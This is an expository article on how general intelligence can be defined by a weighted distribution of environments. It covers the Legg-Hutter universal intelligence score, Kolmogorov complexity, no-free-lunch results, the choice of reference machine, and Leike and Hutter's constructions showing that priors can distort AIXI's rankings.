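# Which Environments Should Define General Intelligence? Universal Priors and Evolutionary Alternatives

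## What does it mean to define intelligence by a distribution of environments?

On one common view in artificial intelligence research, general intelligence is the ability to do well in many kinds of situations rather than at one task. Legg and Hutter (2007) summarize this view in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Turning this definition into a number requires deciding which environments count and how much weight to give each one. These weights form an environment distribution, and changing them can reverse the ranking of two agents.

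Legg and Hutter give some weight to every environment that a computer program can describe, and most of the weight to simple ones. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues object that this leaves almost no weight for environments that contain other agents. They propose the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which favours environments whose inhabitants have survived a process of selection. The two proposals weight environments differently, but both take the rest of their framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards.

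### One agent in one environment

An environment and an agent take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. This repeats without end. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment, written μ, is likewise a rule that gives a probability to each possible next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter allow anything to carry out the agent's rule, including a program or a person pushing buttons.

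Rewards serve the same purpose as instructions for a human test-taker. Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that an agent understands language, so they used rewards, much as a dog trainer uses treats. Because the environment issues the rewards, each environment contains its own goal, and assigning weights to environments also assigns weights to goals. For example, chess in which the agent is rewarded for losing is a different environment from ordinary chess.

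Their illustration is the Two Coins Game. In each round the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and earns a reward for a correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds. An agent that keeps count will then switch its guess to two, unlike an agent that follows a fixed rule.

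An agent's expected value in an environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward it collects there, averaged over random outcomes. Which agent has the higher total can depend on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 the second leads by 936 to about 900, and if the game never ends, both totals are infinite. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, multiplying each by a fixed factor once for every round that has passed. But a factor of 0.95 makes an agent look only about 20 rounds ahead, and for any such horizon, some task requires a longer one.

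Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The Two Coins Game qualifies if a correct guess in round k pays 2^-k, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. With fair coins, always guessing one head then has an expected total reward of 0.5, and always guessing two heads has 0.25. Each environment now determines how much early success matters through the way it spreads rewards over time.

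### Measuring how simple an environment is

Legg and Hutter's set of environments includes every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. This includes random ones such as coin tosses, because a program can calculate the odds even though it can't predict the outcomes. The set is infinite, and Legg and Hutter give more complex environments less weight.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing this reference machine amounts to choosing a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A long record of coin tosses almost always has a high K because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. For environments, Legg and Hutter arrange all the computable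 ones in a numbered list and take K(μ) to be the complexity of μ's number. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

An environment μ has weight 2^-K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight is the probability of generating that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

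Without a further condition, the weights could add up to infinity. There are 2^n strings of n bits. If each of them were the shortest program for some environment, the strings of any one length would contribute a total weight of 2^n × 2^-n = 1, and there is no limit to the lengths. The sum stays finite if only prefix-free programs are allowed, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024) gives the example of a language in which every document ends with an end-of-document command that can appear nowhere else. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that if adding more text after the command makes a new valid program, the set is no longer prefix-free and the sum may again have no bound.

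Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves that the prefix-free condition keeps the total weight at or below 1. In the proof, each program covers the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits, after the point, begin with that program. The program 0 covers the lower half of this range, 10 covers the next quarter, and 110 and 111 cover an eighth each. In general, a program of length l covers an interval of length 2^-l. Two intervals overlap only if one program begins with the other, which the prefix-free condition rules out. The lengths of the intervals therefore add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. The shortest programs for the environments are among these programs, so the weights 2^-K also add up to at most 1.

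Weighting by 2^-K gives the universal distribution, or universal prior. Its weights add up to less than 1 because some valid programs are not the shortest for anything, so strictly speaking they are not probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, assign the missing amount in such cases to an undefined outcome. The shortfall does not affect how agents rank, because dividing every weight by the same constant does not change their order.

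### The Legg-Hutter score

The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ)

On the right, V(π, μ) is agent π's expected reward in environment μ. The factor 2^-K(μ) scales that reward down according to the length of the environment's shortest description. Σ sums the results over every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sum, Υ(π), lies between 0 and 1. The formula has no term for how the agent works inside, or for which senses or limbs it has.

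The weights can be replaced. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of measures by allowing any non-negative weights in place of 2^-K, with the Legg-Hutter score as the prototype.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose order seems clear. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very high value in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and follows the table 90% of the time. In an environment that rewards any action different from the previous one, this learner never picks up the pattern because its table doesn't record its own last action, while a version with a longer memory does. These rankings rest on arguments about how the sum must come out, which nobody has calculated because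 no program can compute K in general.

### Where the formula came from

The weighting is four decades older than the score. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, wanted a general theory of prediction, so he gave sequences of symbols prior probabilities based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce them. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* describes Kolmogorov complexity as a by-product of that project. Solomonoff's sum was infinite, the flaw just described, because his programs were not prefix-free. Levin and Gács in 1974 and Chaitin in 1975 introduced the prefix-free version of complexity, according to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010). That version makes the sum finite.

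*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes two independent lines of work from 1997 and 1998 that based intelligence tests on these ideas. Dowe and Hajek proposed adding problems of inductive inference to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Hernández-Orallo built the C-test, a set of letter series like those in IQ tests but graded by a formal measure of complexity, Levin's Kt. This measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and, unlike K, can be computed. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has complexity 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter d) has complexity 14.

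People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. That looked promising until specialised programs also scored reasonably well on some IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe conclude that the C-test perhaps measures only part of intelligence.

In the C-test, an answer has no effect on what comes next. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, criticize the test for this because success in the world requires actions that change the future. Their own score applies the C-test's idea to environments that respond to the agent's actions. They derived it from an ordering of agents that Hutter had developed for AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, and published a first sketch in 2005.

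### An invented example

Suppose there are only three environments, with K equal to 2, 5 and 10. A reflex agent has a fixed response to each observation, and these responses happen to suit the simplest environment perfectly. A learner loses some reward by exploring, so it does a little worse there, but it copes with all three.

| | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 | Score with weights 2^-K | Score with equal weights |
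| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight 2^-K | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.001 | | |
| Value of reflex agent | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.256 | 0.40 |
| Value of learner | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.87 |

The reflex agent scores higher under the 2^-K weights, because the learner loses 0.05 in the first environment and regains only about 0.022 in the second and less than 0.001 in the third. Under equal weights, the learner scores more than twice as high as the reflex agent. Scores can only be compared within a column, because the 2^-K weights here add up to 0.28 and the equal weights add up to 1.

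The example has one environment at each level of complexity, while the full Legg-Hutter sum has far more complex environments than simple ones. With 32 more environments like the third, the learner would score higher even under 2^-K. The example therefore does not show that the real Legg-Hutter score favors reflexes over learning.

The large number of complex environments can only partly offset their small individual weights, though. Since all the weights sum to at most 1, there must be some complexity beyond which the infinitely many remaining environments together count for almost nothing. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in environments with a K of 100 or less almost completely determines an agent's score, even though almost all environments have a K above 100. The figure of 100 is best taken as an illustration, because the cutoff depends on the reference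 machine.

### Defining, testing and believing

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat definitions and tests of intelligence as closely intertwined, since both can be based on a distribution of tasks. Defining intelligence and testing it are still separate uses of a distribution, and a third use is to represent an agent's own beliefs.

A distribution that defines intelligence has to determine a score for each agent, but nobody has to be able to compute that score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the Legg-Hutter score as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

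A tester has to sample environments, run the agent in each for a limited time and combine the results. The weights must therefore be computable, and Legg and Hutter suggest Kt as a possible substitute for K. The problem was still open in 2010, when Hernández-Orallo and Dowe published a table of definitions and tests with a question mark in the cell for a universal test with reactive environments.

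A tester can sample environments from a different distribution than the one that defines intelligence. If the tester drew 1,000 times from the three invented environments in proportion to 2^-K, the simplest would come up about 886 times and the most complex three or four times. To learn more about the most complex one, the tester could draw all three equally often and weight the results in proportion to 2^-K afterwards, which estimates the same score.

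As a prior, the distribution expresses what an agent believes about its environment before it has observed anything. Solomonoff used it this way for prediction, and AIXI uses it to choose actions. AIXI starts with the weights 2^-K, shifts them towards the environments that best fit its history, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter (2006) show in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that an agent's score under the definition equals its expected value in a single environment that mixes all the computable ones in proportion to 2^-K. An agent that uses exactly this mixture as its prior and plans perfectly therefore gets the highest possible score. The match must include the choice of reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that AIXI has the highest possible score when it and the measure share a reference machine.

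AIXI's top score is not evidence that 2^-K is the right weighting, because under any other weighting, a perfect planner that used those weights as its prior would score highest.

A poor choice of weights also does more harm in a definition of intelligence than in an agent's prior. An agent that starts out thinking that environments full of other agents are unlikely can correct that belief from its observations if it finds itself in one. The weights in a definition stay fixed whatever the agent observes. If all the environments of some kind have a combined weight of one billionth, perfect performance in every one of them adds at most one billionth to the score.

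## Why not weight all environments equally, and why favour simple ones?

Infinitely many environments cannot have equal weights that add up to 1. If each weight were zero, the total would be zero. If each were one billionth, the first billion environments would use up the whole total, leaving nothing for the infinitely many others. Legg and Hutter therefore had to give some environments more weight than others.

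The same arithmetic forces a mild preference for short programs. Fewer than a million environments can each have a weight above one millionth, and a similar limit holds for any other threshold. Since programs can be arbitrarily long, the weights must shrink towards zero as programs get longer. But this argument doesn't determine how fast they shrink or where the decline begins, so halving the weight with each extra bit needs a separate justification. For example, a weighting could give zero weight to programs under 1,000 bits, equal weight to those between 1,000 and 2,000 bits, and progressively less to longer ones.

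Another way to allow equal weights is to make the set of environments finite. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, which would make it a finite machine. But Hibbard also proves that, under one further condition, equal weights on a finite set make the score useless.

### When every agent gets the same score

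In 1997 Wolpert and Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem for optimisation, the search for the best value of an unknown function. All search methods, including random search, perform equally well on average if every possible function is given equal weight. Hibbard's result is the counterpart for agents.

Hibbard's environments are finite-state machines, each with a table that lists the next state, observation and reward for every state and action. The agent sees the observations and rewards but not the state. Hibbard gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, and admits only machines that can never return to a state they have left. Every agent's score then equals the average of the possible rewards. If these are 0 and 1, a skilled planner, a random agent and an agent that tries to lose all score 0.5.

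The proof pairs each machine whose table gives a reward of 0 for, say, pressing "left" in state 7 with the one machine that gives 1 for that move and has an otherwise identical table. Until the agent reaches state 7, the two machines send it the same observations and rewards, so it is equally likely in both to reach state 7 at a given step and press left. Across the pair, that move therefore gets a reward of 0 as often as 1. The same holds for every state, action and time step, so the agent's choices don't affect its average reward.

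This argument depends on the ban on repeated states. If the agent could return to state 7, it would remember the reward for pressing "left" and could act on it. Suppose a machine has a single state and two buttons, each of which always gives a reward of 0 or always gives a reward of 1. There are four such machines. One agent presses left first, stays with left if it was rewarded, and otherwise switches to right. Over the four machines, it averages 0.5 in the first round and 0.75 in the second. An agent that always presses left averages 0.5 in both. Learning therefore helps here even though the machines are weighted equally.

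If the second round has its own state with its own two rewards, there are 16 machines. Eight of them reward pressing left in the first round, and of those, four also reward pressing left in the second round and four do not. The first reward carries no information about the second, and both agents average 0.5.

Hibbard defends the ban on repeated states on physical grounds, since the second law of thermodynamics keeps the universe from returning exactly to an earlier state. People still learn, because they recognise situations similar to earlier ones. Equal weights rule out this kind of learning too, because they make the reward in one state independent of the reward in every other state, however similar the states are. Equal weights and the ban are both needed to make learning worthless.

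Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. This requirement applies to any proposed distribution, including an evolutionary one. Weights of 2^-K are not the only ones that meet it, since equal weights on the one-state machines above also do.

### Simple environments can still be hard to learn

Some critics, including Edmonds in 2006, argued that no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume all environments are weighted equally, which their score does not do. That reply is correct, but it does not settle how much a good agent can gain under the universal distribution.

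Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) answer this question for optimisation in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. They consider functions that equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. The function has a short description if the 1 is at the first point, but if it is at a typical point among a million, the description must include the location, which takes about 20 bits. Equal weights make the two functions equally likely, while the universal distribution strongly favours the first. Under the universal distribution, some search methods therefore do better than others, provided the search space is large enough.

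The same functions limit this advantage. Finding a single 1 at an unknown location among a million points takes about half a million tries on average, whatever the method. Each of these functions is simple, taking 20 bits plus a constant to describe, while a typical function with values 0 and 1 takes about a million bits. So as a group they keep at least a fixed share of the total weight, however large the space becomes. Average search time therefore grows in proportion to the size of the space, even for a method that no computer could run. Everitt and colleagues caution that this share may be very small, so the practical loss may be small too.

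They add that prediction does not have this problem, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guesses. An agent often does have the searcher's problem. An environment that withholds all reward until the agent enters a particular 20-bit password has a short description, but its history gives the agent almost no information about where the reward is. Simplicity weighting meets Hibbard's requirement overall, but not in every simple environment.

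### The case for simplicity

Legg and Hutter's main argument for 2^-K starts from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so using Occam's razor already counts as part of intelligence on such a test.

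They then argue that a test should reward good reasoning rather than luck. Imagine twenty $10 notes on a table. A questioner points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note after every "yes". By the thirteenth note, a sensible player expects the pattern to continue and says "yes". Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. For the sensible player to do better on average, a test has to give more weight to environments in which the simple pattern continues.

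This argument concerns how complex the whole environment is, not how hard it is to do well in it. Legg and Hutter describe an elaborate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Doing well there is very easy, but the world gets a small weight because an agent's hypotheses have to describe the world as well as the rewards.

Legg and Hutter also value the score's coverage, since it includes every computable environment. But countless other weightings would include them all too, because coverage only requires every weight to be positive. They also assume that only computable environments matter. They defend this by noting that no known law of physics is incomputable, and that even if one were found, computable approximations would remain accurate in a huge range of situations.

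Weighting environments by program length is also attractive because it doesn't depend on human tasks. Ordinary intelligence tests reflect their designers' views about how much words, shapes or logic puzzles matter, whereas program length refers to no culture or species. But somebody still has to choose the reference machine, and it isn't obvious that this independence is desirable. Hibbard thinks a measure's usefulness depends mainly on how its weights abstract from our own world. He suggests describing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations because this would bias them towards the physical world.

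Finally, the score has a known upper bound, which is AIXI's score. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI earns the most reward only on average, not in every environment. It explores only as far as it expects the information to increase its later reward, so it needs no separate bonus for curiosity. Hibbard shows that AIXI can do badly in individual environments. For any number of steps, one can build an environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible actions and gives AIXI no reward during those steps, while giving some other agent the maximum.

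A known best agent is useful for theory, but every weighting has one, and nobody can calculate what fraction of AIXI's score a real agent reaches. AIXI also has a weakness in social environments. It is incomputable, so it lies outside the set of environments it considers and cannot represent another AIXI as part of its world. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory allows for other universal agents.

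### Are simple hypotheses more likely to be true?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome measuring intelligence by performance across many environments but reject using Occam's razor to weight them. They call "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. They argue that scientists find simplicity and complexity side by side, with particles making up galaxies and people making up nations. They also ask why one should choose a single hypothesis when several fit the data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, adds that, as far as he knows, philosophers of science have not addressed whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to better decisions.

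The charge that simplicity is vague is the easiest to answer, because Kolmogorov complexity defines it exactly once the reference machine is fixed. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) treats Kolmogorov complexity as the formal version of Occam's razor. Simplicity still depends on the language used, however. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of an equation that is simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another.

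The complaint about choosing one hypothesis also does not apply to AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits its history and acts on the weighted mixture. Dominitz and Manski would probably still object to the weights. In their work on missing data, they criticise researchers who adopt a prior without a credible basis, and they prefer weaker assumptions that yield a range of answers.

One common defence of the claim that simple hypotheses are likelier comes from probability theory. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. The hypothesis "always heads" gives this result a probability of 1, while "fair coin" gives it only 1/1,024, because it spreads its probability over 1,024 possible sequences. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* uses this kind of reasoning to explain why a simple model can beat a flexible one. But this reasoning favours hypotheses that make narrow predictions,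 and those hypotheses need not be short. Both formulas for 2, 4, 6, 8 predict those numbers with certainty, so the data do not favour either formula.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) defends a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. If a learner picks the best-fitting rule from a limited class, we can be confident, given enough data, that its choice is nearly as good as the best rule in that class. A richer class is more likely to contain a rule that fits the sample by accident. Dominitz and Manski quote this argument and accept that simplicity can matter in such a setting. However, the argument applies to classes of hypotheses rather than to single ones, and it guarantees little if every rule in the class is poor.

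The best defence of the universal prior also does not assume that the world is simple. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers a predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses. Suppose its penalty at each step is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Then its total penalty can exceed that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most log2(1/w) bits, where w is that hypothesis's starting weight. If a hypothesis of K bits has weight 2^-K, the predictor's total penalty can exceed that of a 50-bit hypothesis by at most 50 bits over the entire future. If the true hypothesis is complex, the predictor may take longer to find it, but the extra penalty is still finite.

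This reply has two weaknesses. First, as Sterkenburg points out, the guarantee comes from giving every computable hypothesis some weight, so it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. Second, an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can have the guarantee. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs a symbol the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

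The razor can speed up learning if the world has the right kind of structure, and there is some evidence that it does. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, so under equal weights almost all data would look like noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that such data are extremely uncommon in practice. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) examines rules that assign 0 or 1 to every string of seven bits. On cases it has not seen, a learner biased towards simplicity does no better than chance when averaged over all these rules, but it does better than chance on the simpler ones.

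Dominitz and Manski overlook this empirical basis for favouring simplicity. However, it falls well short of showing that an environment's probability halves with each extra bit, so their objection to that narrower claim stands.

### Should simple tasks count for more?

Even a complete defence of Occam's razor would not fully justify the Legg-Hutter score. The razor supports expecting a simple environment until the agent learns otherwise, but the score also requires that success in a simple environment should count for more. The conference version of Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* makes this objection, although its reviewers had discouraged him from including it. When an agent looks for a program that explains its observations, a shorter program is a better answer. An intelligence test uses programs as the questions, and longer ones tend to be harder,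 so arguably they deserve more weight.

Legg and Hutter's banknote game is meant to close this gap but only partly does. The game rewards the sensible player only if "yes always pays" has more weight than "yes pays except on the thirteenth note". These two environments look identical for twelve rounds, so the argument compares environments that share a history. It does not settle how much an easy puzzle should count relative to a hard one that looks different from the start.

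The C-Test shows that a test can reward Occam's razor without letting easy items dominate the result. Each of its letter series has one continuation that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the test rewards Occam's razor on easy and hard items alike. If weights halved with each unit of complexity, a series of complexity 9 would count 32 times as much as one of complexity 14.

Dominitz and Manski's objection applies in full if we read 2^-K as the actual chance of meeting an environment, which would make the score an agent's expected success. The universal predictor's guarantee does not answer this objection, because a definition's weights stay fixed, unlike a predictor's, which are updated as data arrive.

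### How Google DeepMind uses the score

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. The report treats intelligence as a continuum measured by the Legg-Hutter score, with AIXI at the far end. However, it describes its use of the score as "not literal", taking it as inspiration without calculating any scores.

Their working definitions refer to people instead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every domain of human interest. They illustrate such a group with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They use the score to justify leaving these boundaries rough, since the exact thresholds on a continuum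 matter less than the distance between them.

They also limit what we can conclude from AIXI's top ranking. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained language model would first give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised system might do better on particular benchmarks. AIXI is certain to outperform it only as the set of tasks becomes broad enough to approach the full Legg-Hutter sum.

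Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. They suggest that anyone who finds the set too broad could restrict it to tasks "of current and future human interest". Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention the option of making those tasks less probable instead. Either change would give up some of the independence from human tasks that Legg and Hutter considered an advantage of the score in 2007.

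## How much does the choice of reference machine decide?

The weight 2^-K depends on the length of a program, which depends on the reference machine that runs it. The invariance theorem limits how much complexity values can differ between two machines. This limit is tight enough for prediction, but switching machines can still reverse the ranking of the same agents.

### The invariance theorem

Suppose U and V are reference machines, and an interpreter of c bits lets U run programs meant for V. Any program for V then also works on U if the interpreter goes in front of it. So for every object x,

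K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

An interpreter in the other direction gives the opposite bound, possibly with a different constant. Neither constant depends on x. In Bédard's example of the programming languages LISP and Python, a single number limits how much the shortest programs for the same output can differ in length, whatever that output is. The theorem requires that each machine can run the other's programs once a fixed prefix is added. A universal machine that only accepted programs written as rows of ones would not meet this requirement, because a 20-bit program could take up to a million ones.

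According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I*, Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that complexity estimates based on different reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. His example was the text of *War and Peace*, whose complexity is presumably millions of bits, so a difference of a few hundred hardly matters.

The choice of reference machine also hardly matters for an ideal predictor. The limit on the predictor's total extra penalty depends on the logarithm of the weight it gives the true hypothesis, so if changing the machine makes that hypothesis 10 bits longer, the limit rises by only 10 bits.

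The Legg-Hutter score uses the weights, not their logarithms, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024, and a hundred extra bits divide it by about 10^30. The theorem therefore guarantees only that an agent keeps at least 2^-c of its score when the machine changes. With c = 10, a score of 0.8 could fall to about 0.0008.

A much smaller change can reverse a ranking. In the invented example with three environments, the reflex agent beat the learner by 0.256 to 0.229 because the environment that suited the reflex agent had a complexity of only 2. If a second machine swaps the complexities of the two simplest environments, that environment has a complexity of 5 and the other has 2. No complexity changes by more than three bits, but the learner now wins by 0.251 to 0.081.

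Even in prediction, the constant is harmless only if the predictor is ideal. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider predictors that only approximate the ideal mixture, as trained neural networks might. If such a predictor's average loss exceeds the ideal by η bits, its extra error in an environment of weight w can be proportional to η/w. For η = 0.001 and w = 2^-20, that ratio is about 1,000. On a machine that needs ten more bits to describe the same environment, the ratio is about a million. The weighted average of the extra error over all environments is only proportional to η, so large errors occur only in environments that have little weight on the chosen machine.

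### A machine that favours one environment

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could affect how agents compare, but they did not think this ruled out simply picking one. Hibbard proved in 2008 that some restriction on the choice is necessary. For any environment, there is a reference machine that makes an agent's score almost exactly half the agent's value in that one environment.

Take chess as the chosen environment. Hibbard's machine responds to its input as follows:

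- The one-bit program "1" produces chess.
- A program that starts with between one and ten zeros, followed by a 1, never halts.
- A program that starts with eleven zeros runs whatever follows as an ordinary machine would.

The machine is universal because it can run any ordinary program prefixed with eleven zeros. Chess has a complexity of 1 and therefore a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs a program at least eleven bits longer than before, so all the others together weigh less than 0.001.

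Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of rewards. Hibbard's reference machine can reverse that ranking. If Deep Blue's value in chess is 0.9 and the learner's is 0.1, Deep Blue scores at least 0.45 on this machine, and the learner scores less than 0.051 however well it does in other environments.

AIXI can lose in the same way. If the score's reference machine gives half the weight to Hibbard's environment that withholds reward from AIXI, an agent designed for that environment can outscore AIXI, because AIXI uses a different reference machine.

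### Heaven and hell

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, took this much further. Hutter was criticizing his own work, since he had devised AIXI and co-invented the score. They call a set of weights a universal prior if it gives every environment in their class a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. They also use lower semicomputable priors, meaning that a program can approach each weight from below, though there may be no way to compute how close it has come. Such priors correspond to universal machines that run random bits as their programs, so choosing a prior amounts to choosing a machine.

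The basic tool is a lemma about mixing, which lets us turn any universal prior into another by multiplying all its weights by 0.001 and then adding 0.999 to the weight of any single environment. The result is still a universal prior because every environment has a positive weight and a program can approach the weights from below. It also satisfies the invariance theorem as well as the original did.

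Now suppose the first action in the chosen environment determines all later rewards. Pressing "left" leads to heaven, a reward of 1 forever, and pressing "right" leads to hell, a reward of 0 forever. Suppose also that a skilled agent that scored 0.9 under the old prior happens to press right first, while a poor agent that scored 0.1 presses left.

| | Old score | 0.999 × value in the new environment | 0.001 × old score | New score |
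| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled agent, presses right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Poor agent, presses left | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.9991 |

Under the new prior, every agent that presses left scores above 0.999 and every agent that presses right scores below 0.001. No agent scores in between, at least among the deterministic agents that Leike and Hutter consider. (An agent that tossed a coin for its first action would score about a half.)

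Anyone who knows AIXI's first action can choose a reference machine that rigs the score against it. If that action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven, AIXI scores almost 0, while agents that start differently score almost 1. What the agents learn afterwards makes no noticeable difference to their scores.

### The dogmatic prior

The heaven-and-hell example changes the weights in the score. Leike and Hutter also construct a bad prior for AIXI itself, from which it does not recover even though it revises its weights as observations come in.

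For any policy that a program can carry out, such as never acting, we can construct a prior that penalizes deviation. In this example, we define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments until the agent acts, then gives it zero reward forever. We give this environment 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Leike and Hutter call the result the dogmatic prior, because the threat of hell, meaning permanent zero reward, makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary rule.

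Suppose doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.3 under the ordinary mixture, because some environments give high rewards whatever AIXI does. The threatening environment gives the same rewards as the ordinary mixture as long as AIXI does nothing, so the expected reward stays at 0.3. If AIXI acts, it assigns a probability of about 0.999 to ending up in hell. Even if the ordinary mixture then gave the maximum reward, the expected reward from acting would be only about 0.001, so AIXI does nothing.

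AIXI also never finds out whether the threat is real, because while it obeys, both possibilities predict the same observations and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. It would break the rule only if it expected a reward of less than about 0.001 from obeying.

A predictor cannot get stuck like this, because its guesses do not affect what it sees. AIXI learns to predict how much reward its own behaviour will bring, but it may never learn how much reward other behaviour would have brought. A bad prior is therefore harder to correct in an agent than in a predictor, because the agent's observations will correct it only if the agent's behaviour produces the relevant evidence.

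The damage can occur in very simple tasks. Suppose AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogmatic rule gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows the rule and is right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. The problem disappears if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, because a threat about later rewards then doesn't affect its choices.

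### AIXI near the bottom, idleness near the top

These constructions have two consequences for the Legg-Hutter score. The first is that a version of AIXI, still a perfect planner with a universal prior, can score as close to the minimum as one likes on an ordinary machine. An agent that does the opposite of AIXI and tries to minimise its reward scores close to the lowest possible value. No program can carry out the perfect minimiser, but a table can store its actions for the first thousand or million steps. If the table is long enough, discounting makes everything after it negligible. Leike and Hutter then choose the dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow this table.

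The second keeps the agent fixed and changes the machine used to compute the score. If the score uses the dogmatic prior for doing nothing, the best possible agent behaves almost like the idle one. The idle agent's score can then be brought within any chosen margin of the maximum, meaning the highest score any agent can reach on that machine, which may be well below 1. The same can be done for any agent that a program can carry out, using a dogmatic prior for that agent's behavior.

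If agents have a fixed, finite lifetime, a reference machine can even make them all score equally. In Leike and Hutter's example, agents live for m steps and choose between two actions at each step. Each program on this machine starts with m extra bits, and a 1 in position k swaps the meanings of the two actions at step k. Because these bits are random, each action is equally likely to have either meaning, so no choice is better than any other. This resembles a no-free-lunch result, though it comes from a universal prior.

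Pareto optimality avoids the choice of reference machine by dropping the weights, but it doesn't distinguish between agents. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this definition, and Leike and Hutter prove that every other agent does too. Wherever another agent would act differently, some environment produces the same history up to that point, then gives the original agent full reward forever and the other agent none. So no agent that acts differently can do at least as well in every environment.

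### How different is a bad machine from a good one?

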